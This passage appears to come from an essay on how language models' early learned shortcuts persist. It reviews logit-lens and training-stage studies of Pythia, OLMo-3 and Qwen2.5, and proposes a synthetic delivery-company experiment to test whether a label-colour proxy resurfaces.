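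Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, applied the logit lens to fully trained Pythia models, including two of the sizes that Dahiya and Blondin had studied. In the four smaller models, the average lead of "Mary" peaked partway through the layers and shrank before the output. If the old preference for "John" had survived as a provisional answer, we might expect "John" to lead in the middle layers. Because these are averages, "John" could still have led for a while on some sentences.

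Kou and colleagues tested copies of OLMo-3 from several stages of training, without letting any of them reason. The model took "some" to mean "not all" 76% of the time before its training in reasoning, 40% after training on examples of reasoning, and 32% at the end. Switching off the final model's reasoning therefore didn't restore the answer it usually gave before that training.

The effect of reasoning on OLMo-3 also shrank, from 32 percentage points at an intermediate stage to about 3 at the end. The model seems to have needed reasoning to reach this reading at first and later given it immediately, much as many of Boissin and colleagues' participants came to do with the right price of the ball. Other training methods had different effects. A version of Qwen2.5 trained on another model's reasoning made the everyday inference 86% of the time, up from 41%.

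None of these researchers chose the early error or controlled when the model learned it. To do both, they could invent a delivery company that sends parcels by van, boat or train depending on what is inside. In the early records, the colour of the label always matches the contents, so a model can succeed using colour alone. In the later records, it often doesn't. One model would train on the early records and then the later ones, a second on the same records in random order, and a third on only the later records. Because the company is invented, no model could have learned the colour rule from human text.

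The researchers would save copies during training to confirm that the first model relied on colour at first. Once all three models almost always chose correctly with full reasoning, the researchers would limit the reasoning and read answers from the middle layers. The test parcels would have contents that call for a van and a label that suggests a boat. If a model with too little computation guesses, its errors should divide evenly between boat and train, say 15% of answers each. If it relies on colour, it should choose boats much more often than trains, perhaps 25% against 5%. If the model that saw the records in random order showed the same imbalance, that would mean only that colour is easier to use. A larger imbalance in the first model than in the random-order model would be evidence that the early proxy had survived and returned.
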